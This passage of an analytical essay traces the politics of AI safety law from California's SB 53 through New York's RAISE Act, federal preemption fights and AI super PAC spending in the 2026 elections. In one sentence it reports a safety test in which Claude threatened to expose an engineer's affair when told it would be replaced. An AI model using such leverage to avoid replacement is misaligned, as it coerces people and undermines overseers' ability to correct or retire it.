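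SB 53 looks a lot like what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Developers write their own safety plans and have 15 days to report most incidents, cloud companies don't have to check their customers, and whistleblower protection is narrower than in SB 1047. But SB 53 left out Anthropic's proposal that courts judge the quality of a company's plan after a catastrophe, so the backers conceded more in 2025 than Anthropic, the friendliest large developer, had demanded a year earlier.

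Victims of a disaster could still sue, because SB 53 preserves all existing rights and remedies, including ordinary negligence law. A company that had broken its own published framework would find it hard to defend itself before a jury. The law gives victims better evidence than they would otherwise have, but it does not specify how judges should treat that evidence.

### The September amendments

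Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and initially limited it to whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. He added the transparency rules in the summer, after the working group reported. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. They also limited the bill to companies with at least $100 million in revenue, to spare start-ups.

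The most important concessions came on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The privacy committee listed 13 ways the bill had narrowed since the committee last saw it. The amendments removed compulsory audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. Companies would also no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. The committee pointed out that the new whistleblower rules would not protect outside testers or auditors of a company's models.

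As in 2024, legislators reduced a bill's burden on identifiable companies shortly before it reached the governor. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. The equivalent vote on SB 1047 had been 30 to 9, so SB 53 faced nearly as many opponents despite being much milder. This suggests that the concessions helped SB 53 less with senators than with Newsom.

### Who took which side

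Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, a safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The committee's list has more than 50 supporters and nine opponents, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had eventually outnumbered its supporters by more than three to one. Many of the supporters had also backed SB 1047 in 2024, including the Future of Life Institute, SEIU California and ParentsTogether Action. The University of California was also on the list, and it would probably get CalCompute if the state ever built it.

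The biggest change was among the opponents. None of the large AI developers was listed as an opponent under its own name, and neither was Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator. The Chamber of Progress and four other business groups opposed SB 53 outright. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association had told legislators in 2024 that no amendment could save SB 1047. This time they said they would drop their opposition in return for changes, and they thanked Wiener for the ones he had already made.

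These three associations still had many complaints. They thought a $1 million penalty was too much for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have 60 days to fix a violation before being penalized. They worried that hackers could obtain the confidential summaries and that developers could be held responsible for models other companies had modified. They also objected, as CalChamber had in 2024, that the bill spared small developers of dangerous models, and they quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek.

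Some companies absent from the list still took an interest in the bill. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a Politico story reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta. Meta also belonged to the Chamber of Progress, so it could leave some of the public opposition to that trade association.

Anthropic clearly endorsed SB 53, which it had not done for SB 1047. Its letter mentions the confidential summaries of internal risks, so it was backing the bill as amended in September. The company said the bill would formalise what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did. It also warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

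That warning describes a collective action problem among the companies. Every developer may want the whole industry to test carefully, but each gains a few weeks on its rivals by testing less. A developer that tests carefully alone would fall behind, so a law that binds them all would leave each better off. A developer with expensive safety procedures has a further reason to want such a law, since its competitors would bear some of the same costs. Anthropic's interest in safety and its commercial interest therefore both favoured SB 53, and we can't tell from its letter which mattered more.

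### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while SB 53 was before the legislature. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported SB 53, said OpenAI had demanded to know which journalists and congressional offices his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Several other non-profit critics also received subpoenas.

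Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account, saying OpenAI wanted to find out who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk, who was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and Kwon said a group that joins a lawsuit should expect questions. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other rules. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk was behind them.

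Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about Encode's money and its contacts with Musk. It accounts less well for the demand for messages to legislators about a state bill, or for the subpoena to the Midas Project, which had not joined the case. Lawyers often ask for far more than they need, so the breadth of the requests doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. But a large company can send a subpoena at little cost, while a small group has to find a lawyer and spend weeks replying. Subpoenas from a concentrated interest can therefore make collective action more expensive for the other side, whatever the intent.

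The subpoenas do not seem to have changed the outcome. Encode kept sponsoring the bill, and the public argument began too late to influence Newsom's decision to sign it.

### Why Newsom signed it

Two of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 would also have justified vetoing SB 53, which he signed. He had complained that SB 1047 ignored small models, but SB 53 places its main duties on even fewer companies. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's text that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. He had also complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model, and SB 53 generally does too. These objections were evidently not what kept him from signing SB 1047.

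His third objection, about evidence, was easier to answer in 2025 because the working group had supplied the expert study he wanted and models had become more capable. The privacy committee could cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after being told that he was about to replace it. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke bad behaviour, so the test showed what a model might do but not whether models were harming the public. Still, it was the kind of evidence that Lofgren and Newsom had found lacking in 2024.

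The report also gave Newsom political cover to sign SB 53 without admitting that the veto had been a mistake, because his own experts had since told him what a good law would look like. In its signing statement, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) called the law responsive to the experts' report. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored the bill to win Newsom's support.

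The lower cost to industry probably mattered even more. Suppose a $2 million campaign would reduce a bill's chance of becoming law by 50 percentage points. A company would pay for the campaign if the bill would cost it $20 million, because it would save $10 million on average, but not if the bill would cost it $1 million, because it would save only $500,000. For developers that already published safety policies and system cards, SB 53 was much closer to the $1 million bill. Investors also had less to fear, because SB 53 imposed almost no duties on the start-ups they owned and no new liability on developers of open-weight models for what strangers did with those models.

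This also helps explain why the industry split. Companies all have reason to fight a bill that is expensive for everyone. If the bill mostly requires what the leading companies already do, some of them can gain from it, and the others have less reason to spend money on stopping it. Anthropic's endorsement let Newsom cite the support of a large Californian developer, but it came after the September amendments and partly resulted from the lower cost.

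Federal politics also favored a mild state law. Congress had considered a ban on state AI laws earlier in the year, which gave the backers a reason to settle for a mild law they could get at once. It also gave Newsom a chance to show that California would act when Washington did not. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents, and it gives way to any federal law that overrides it. A company that wanted one national standard could accept these terms, and might hope that Congress would copy SB 53 rather than write a stricter law.

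These changes happened together, so nobody can say for certain which was decisive. The best clue is that the audit requirement was dropped, even though it followed the report's advice and would not have taken effect until 2030. This suggests that the report's authority was not enough to get a provision into law. Newsom's experts gave him a reason to sign some kind of law, but the cost to developers seems to have limited what it could contain. The theory of concentrated interests predicts that a veto will be followed by a second bill the largest firms can accept, and SB 53 fits that prediction closely.

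### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the state's online portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risks. There seems to be no public count of what companies have sent in. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and Cal OES does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, when the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due. Even then, a low number of incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the definition leaves out most events in which nobody is hurt.

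The first prominent accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards its own framework required at that risk level.

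OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't needed. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards applied only to models that could also work with a high degree of autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

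Both sides' arguments depended on a document that OpenAI had written itself. The law gives companies some reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. But the accusation also shows that the law worked to some extent, because an outside group could compare a developer's promises with its actions, and the state could punish a mismatch. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity.

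The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones. No lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public since. Fortune put the possible penalties in the millions of dollars, but OpenAI would owe that much only if it were liable for several violations.

### The audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent audits of AI (chapters 178 and 179 of that year's statutes). Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1405. The Assembly had passed SB 813 by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

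SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

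AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Under the independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from several of the rules if they follow their own profession's standards, so accounting firms will be able to enter this market more easily than most newcomers.

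Registration could be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would owe $100,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily pay that, but a small non-profit that tests models might not be able to.

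Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 states this explicitly, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies have a small incentive to volunteer, because a court can consider an audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm. The incentive was much larger in an early version of SB 813, under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, which was good for future victims but left companies with less reason to seek certification.

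SB 813 had fewer and less familiar supporters than SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the sponsor as Fathom, an AI policy organisation that promotes this kind of verification. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill, as did the Alliance for Secure AI and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. Encode and the Secure AI Project would support it only with amendments. TechNet opposed it because other states were writing different audit rules. CalChamber objected that the seven-member commission then in the bill could not possibly understand every industry that uses AI. The final version has no commission, just as the final SB 1047 had no Frontier Model Division.

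Trade associations had earlier opposed compulsory audits, arguing that there were hardly any qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards. Their concern was reasonable, since a bad audit can falsely reassure people. The two laws should weaken that argument by the end of the decade, because a legislature that wants compulsory audits will then have a register of auditors and some published criteria to build on.

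In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill much like SB 53 but with mandatory yearly audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing of the most powerful models and for the power to block unsafe ones, much as regulators can ground an aircraft. In 2024, his company had warned that the state might enforce the wrong safety practices. The largest developers were now asking for more than California had enacted, so it is hard to blame SB 813's voluntary design on their opposition alone.

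The 2026 laws restore little of what SB 1047's backers lost in 2024. The bill's compulsory audits would have begun in 2026. California instead plans to identify good auditors by 2028 and register them by 2029, and frontier developers still won't have to hire one. The state has not revived the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models or the shutdown requirement in any form.

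The day after he signed the audit bills, Newsom signed laws to protect children from chatbots and other technology, with fines of up to $1 million for each child a company harms. Under SB 53, a developer could be fined at most $1 million for failing to report an incident in which its model killed thousands of people.

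## New York, Congress and the 2026 elections

Many of the people and companies that fought over SB 1047 fought each other again over a similar bill in New York, attempts in Washington to override state AI laws, and seats in Congress. The industry did best in New York, where the governor made the final decision, as in California.

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025. Andrew Gounardes carried it in the state Senate. The legislature passed it in June, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53.

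The June version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same limits SB 1047 would have set for a model that cost $100 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, could bargain over the bill's contents. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year. She also had an easy threat to make, because the bill would die if she did nothing by the end of December.

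Hochul used nearly all of that time, and technology companies spent it lobbying against the bill. She first proposed replacing almost all of its text with language modelled on SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. Legislators thought this went too far. The two sides settled on a version based on California's law but stricter in places, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

| Provision | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | SB 53 |
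|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

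New York's legislators gave up the ban and nine tenths of the fines. In return, they kept the 72-hour deadline, and developers must describe their precautions "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their "approach". A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive reports and oversee compliance. The office resembles the Frontier Model Division that California's legislators cut from SB 1047.

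The legislators were in a weak position. If they preferred some bill to none, they should have accepted almost any version once they believed that Hochul would let the bill die. But letting it die would have hurt her politically. She was running for re-election in 2026, and on 11 December President Trump had ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, so letting the bill die that month might have looked like giving in to him. This probably helps explain why legislators kept any provisions that California's law lacked.

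Hochul gave the industry much of what it wanted by removing from New York's bill the provisions that developers had most disliked in SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result. Leading the Future, a campaign committee funded by AI investors and executives, opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Hochul may also have had her own reasons for the changes, since a company that complies with SB 53 can comply with a near-copy of it at little extra cost. And the industry is unlikely to have asked for a new regulator at its own expense.

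After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its backers needed another year and a second campaign to get a law. In New York, Hochul reached much the same result in six months by rewriting the original bill instead of vetoing it. The amending bills reached the legislature in January 2026, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why Washington suited the industry

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. Suppose 20 states each consider a safety bill, and stopping or softening each one costs the industry $2 million, or $40 million in total. A $15 million campaign for a federal law that overrides them all would be worth paying for if it had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of success.

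Safety groups, by contrast, have to win state by state, and could then lose all of those laws in a single vote in Congress. If Congress overrode the states without writing rules of its own, the groups would have to start again with a federal bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a minority of senators could block that bill and leave the country without any rules.

Congress also passes much of its legislation in a few enormous bills that members of the majority party can't easily vote against. A provision in one of them may get little attention, which helps whoever has the staff to write and track it.

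In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The bill passed the House by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it.

### How the Senate struck out the moratorium

Republicans were using a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority, as long as its provisions concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban, usually called the moratorium, as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

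The moratorium covered far more than frontier models, so its supporters faced far more opposition than SB 1047's opponents had in California. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected to it in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in June. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws that protect children online, and musicians feared losing laws like Tennessee's, which forbids copying a performer's voice without permission. Within the industry, large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued against it.

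Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for some of these laws. She then decided that the exemptions were too weak and proposed removing the whole provision. On 1 July, the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

That vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. A senator who would have accepted the moratorium a day earlier gained nothing by voting to keep it when it was going to fail anyway.

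The industry's main difficulty was that it now needed to pass legislation. In Sacramento it could win by stopping a bill at any one of several stages. In the Senate, the moratorium's opponents had that advantage. They had to agree only that Congress should not abolish the states' rules, and could disagree about what AI rules should look like.

This coalition was better organised and better connected than most diffuse interests. An attorney general has a large staff and a personal stake in being able to enforce the state's laws, and a Republican governor can get a Republican senator on the phone. Parents' groups and musicians had already organised around specific harms. Catastrophic risk was probably a minor consideration for most of these people. Safety groups benefited because the industry had asked for so much that it threatened the whole coalition at once. A narrower ban, covering only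 laws on frontier models, would have given governors and musicians much less reason to fight.

Nobody outside the companies can say what the attempt cost them, because federal lobbying reports don't give an amount for each bill.

### The executive order and the stalemate of 2026

House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in the autumn of 2025, but gave up in early December. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He also told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. That exemption would have removed some of the moratorium's most sympathetic opponents from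 the next fight over preemption.

Only Congress or a court can override a state law; a president cannot do so by executive order. A court can strike one down if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The Justice Department announced its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, and lawyers have suggested several arguments it could use against the RAISE Act and similar laws.

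Opponents of state AI laws could argue in court that making a company publish its views on the dangers of its own products violates its freedom of speech. They could also argue, as Andreessen Horowitz did against SB 1047, that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate trade too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from pigs raised in other states. A third argument is that federal AI policy already displaces state law. This looks weakest while Congress has passed no law on frontier AI that a state law could contradict.

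The order could still work by frightening legislators. In early 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The federal government can threaten a state's broadband money with almost no effort, and a thinly populated state has a lot to lose. The threat didn't stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. California's and New York's disclosure rules were both still law in November 2026.

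The White House proposed a framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules, but Brown and colleagues saw little movement towards it in Congress as of June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would combine federal rules for advanced models with preemption of state laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the act would give supporters of state laws something in exchange for losing them. They could still hold out for more, because the state laws would stay in force if talks failed.

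By September, the leaders of all the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that Trump called this a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. A president can veto legislation that companies want as easily as legislation that safety groups want. In December, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that she still expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the new Congress, though she thought a federal standard had become possible.

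### The campaign committees

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC can accept unlimited donations, including from companies, and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Its donors also include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The committee says it favours regulation, but by Congress rather than the states.

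Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, believes the investors were reacting to Anthropic's support for state laws. He gave this account to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. His trade association had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, so he had a stake in the argument. The timing also fits a simpler explanation. The industry had just lost a Senate vote 99 to 1, and members of Congress who owed their seats partly to its money might vote differently next time.

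Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, set up a network called Public First to counter Leading the Future. He told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic added $20 million. Carson objected to the idea that the network was Anthropic's tool. By his figures, the company supplied two fifths of the money, which is still a large share to come from a company that the safety groups want to regulate.

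In 2024 the bill's backers could offer politicians little except expertise and good publicity. Two years later they could pay for advertising on the same scale as the industry. By late June 2026, according to figures Rogelberg cites, AI committees had spent more than $50 million on the year's elections, nearly $28 million of it from the safety side and $22 million from Leading the Future and its allies. The total was more than 60 times what Meta and Google together spent lobbying California in the first half of 2024.

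Olson's theory can account for a large donor like Anthropic, but the company also had a commercial reason to want laws that bound its competitors. Part of the safety side's new strength therefore came from a second concentrated interest that wanted roughly the same laws.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, a rich and very Democratic part of Manhattan. Jerry Nadler was retiring from the seat, and the primary winner was almost certain to take it. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first big target. The committee had accepted the final version of the RAISE Act but still attacked him over it. One early advertisement argued that laws like the act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

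Leading the Future had a reason to attack Bores anyway. Kovacevich thinks both sides were mainly sending a message to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted them to expect trouble if they wrote AI laws without the industry's agreement, and Public First wanted them to expect help if they did. In an article listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), Bores similarly said every other politician would draw a lesson from the race.

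A threat of this kind can cost the industry little for each legislator it deters. If $8 million spent against one candidate persuaded ten legislators elsewhere to drop their bills, the industry would have paid $800,000 per bill. But the threat works only if those legislators expect nobody to spend money in their defence. Suppose an ambitious legislator has a 50 per cent chance of winning a seat in Congress, hostile advertising would cut that to 40 per cent, and friendly advertising would bring it back to 48. Writing an AI bill would then lower the legislator's chance by two points instead of ten, and the publicity from the bill might make up for that.

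Public First and its allies therefore had to show that they would support candidates who came under attack. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million and said he was responding to threats to make examples of candidates like Bores. Committees linked to Anthropic spent $19.26 million for Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which takes its figures from federal filings.

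Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by 35 per cent to 39.1. The money on each side was almost equal, at about $18 million and $19 million, if the total includes the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put behind Lasher. Without that $10 million, Bores's side had more than twice as much as its opponents, which would make its spending look wasted.

The loss was also a poor result for Leading the Future. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he told both groups of AI donors that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Carson had said beforehand that his side would win either way. The industry had spent $8 million opposing one supporter of state AI laws, and the winner was another supporter, who had less expertise in the subject and less reason to be grateful to Anthropic.

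Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attack had backfired, because Bores was polling in single digits before it began. Calvin was a partisan in this fight, and a candidate's support often rises once a campaign starts, so the attack can't explain all of Bores's gains. But it made him nationally known, and its funders included prominent Trump supporters, whom few Manhattan Democrats would want to please. Leading the Future did not celebrate when Bores lost.

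The rescue also opened Bores to attack. His rivals called him a pawn in a civil war between two companies, and Leading the Future said he was bought and paid for. Before Anthropic's money arrived, he had been an underdog whom billionaires were trying to defeat, which is a better position in a Democratic primary. Safety groups that accept a company's help have a harder time presenting their cause as the public's.

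In Utah, Fiefia won his state Senate race the same week, after months of criticising AI committees and the White House. Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". Two races are limited evidence, but a legislator deciding whether to write an AI bill in 2027 has less to fear than Leading the Future intended.

### Scott Wiener's race

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Preliminary results from the June primary gave him 41 per cent, ahead of Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, with about 29, and Saikat Chakrabarti, with nearly 15 (Rodríguez, 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). California sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party, so Wiener and Chan, both Democrats, met again in November.

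Public First supported Wiener. Its affiliate Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that backed him and spent much of its money attacking Chakrabarti, according to Legis1. The $500,000 was about one fortieth of what the safety side spent on Bores.

Abundant Future's other funders included Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who had fought SB 1047. Many technology executives also gave Wiener's own campaign the legal maximum. Wiener had spent years trying to make it easier to build housing in San Francisco, a cause popular with the investors who had opposed his AI bill. A donor has to support or oppose the whole candidate, and for Tan the AI bill evidently wasn't decisive.

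Leading the Future seems to have left Wiener alone, at least early on. In June, The Information reported that the rival committees were not yet facing each other in any race besides Bores's. Wiener would have made a more obvious example than Bores, because he had led the country's most famous campaign for AI regulation. But he was much better known to his voters and had rich friends in the industry, so attacking him would probably have cost more and achieved less.

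Connie Chan conceded to Scott Wiener on 4 November, when he led by 55.5 per cent to 44.5 (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026). Nancy Pelosi, who had called SB 1047 ill-informed, had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

Wiener's victory is weak evidence of what San Francisco thinks of AI laws, since housing and local loyalties also mattered, but it is better evidence about the risks of being a policy entrepreneur. In 2024, Transformer alleged that the investor Ron Conway seemed to be threatening Wiener's career over SB 1047. Two years later, Wiener won a seat in Congress, where he will be able to work on the kind of federal law that OpenAI said it preferred to a Californian one.

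### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future became more careful after June. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. In the primaries, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. Other counts put spending on that race at $27 million, probably because donors such as Larsen also spent money outside the two networks.

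Only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general election races. This makes sense if they cared more about earning the gratitude of members of Congress than about changing which party won. In a safe seat, the primary decides who wins and few people vote in it, and a committee that helps the likely winner can expect that person to listen to it afterwards. Kovacevich pointed out that AI committees mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway. A committee's success rate is therefore weak evidence of its influence.

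The advertisements fit the same strategy. The investigative group Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan was about AI. The committees would presumably have promoted lighter AI rules in their advertisements if they had thought such rules were popular.

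Outsiders also had trouble tracing the money. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The committee did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI committees had backed also lost, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

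Public First claimed too much. Democrats won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, states where their party had long seemed to have no chance. In a year like that, a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whether or not an AI company helped. Hashim says that safety committees "won big", but a committee that mostly supported Democrats would have done well for the same reason. Measuring what either side's money achieved would require comparing its candidates with similar ones it spent nothing on, and nobody seems to have done this yet.

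AI itself decided few votes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a national poll in which fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue. If all of them had switched parties over it, the margin between the parties would have moved by at most one percentage point. That could decide a very close race, and Carson argued that winning in politics means "stitching together intense voters", however few of them there are. By that reasoning, a diffuse interest can gain power without persuading everybody if it has enough supporters who care about little else, as campaigners on guns and abortion do.

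Politicians treated AI as more important than they had in 2024. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key contested races. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had advised on SB 1047, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

Much of the new anger was about data centres. On the same day, 40 of 41 jurisdictions voted for limits on them, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). People who live near a data centre worry about their electricity bills and water supply, where they have a larger and more visible stake than they do in preventing a catastrophe. They can be useful allies for safety groups, much as governors and musicians were in 2025. But Congress could satisfy them by limiting where companies build, without regulating AI models.

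Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing, government approval of the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws. This forecast may be optimistic. Hashim's publication had accused Newsom in 2024 of caving in to billionaires, and Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate even if they held the 56 seats that seemed likely the morning after the election. They would also need the signature of a president who had called the industry's own appeal for legislation a conspiracy.

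The Democrats don't agree among themselves either. A Democratic insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Some want to ban new data centres or impose taxes to protect workers, and others want to start by turning California's and New York's disclosure rules into federal law. Still others have taken up the safety groups' demands, including independent audits of frontier models.

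## Rival explanations of the outcome

People who fought over SB 1047 still disagree about which side had the concentrated interest. Many supporters think a few rich companies defeated the public. Many opponents think a few rich donors almost got their way at the expense of start-ups and ordinary users of AI. Others put less weight on money and organisation and more on the bill's flaws or on a system that lets one governor overrule 78 legislators.

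### Whether industry money beat the public

Teri Olle, who directed Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said on the day of the veto that the bill's failure "demonstrates the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" (*Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support*, 2024). The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin that AI companies mainly wanted to avoid liability but couldn't admit it, "so they make other arguments instead". Transformer also blamed leading Democrats, who had asked for a federal law that had almost no chance of passing.

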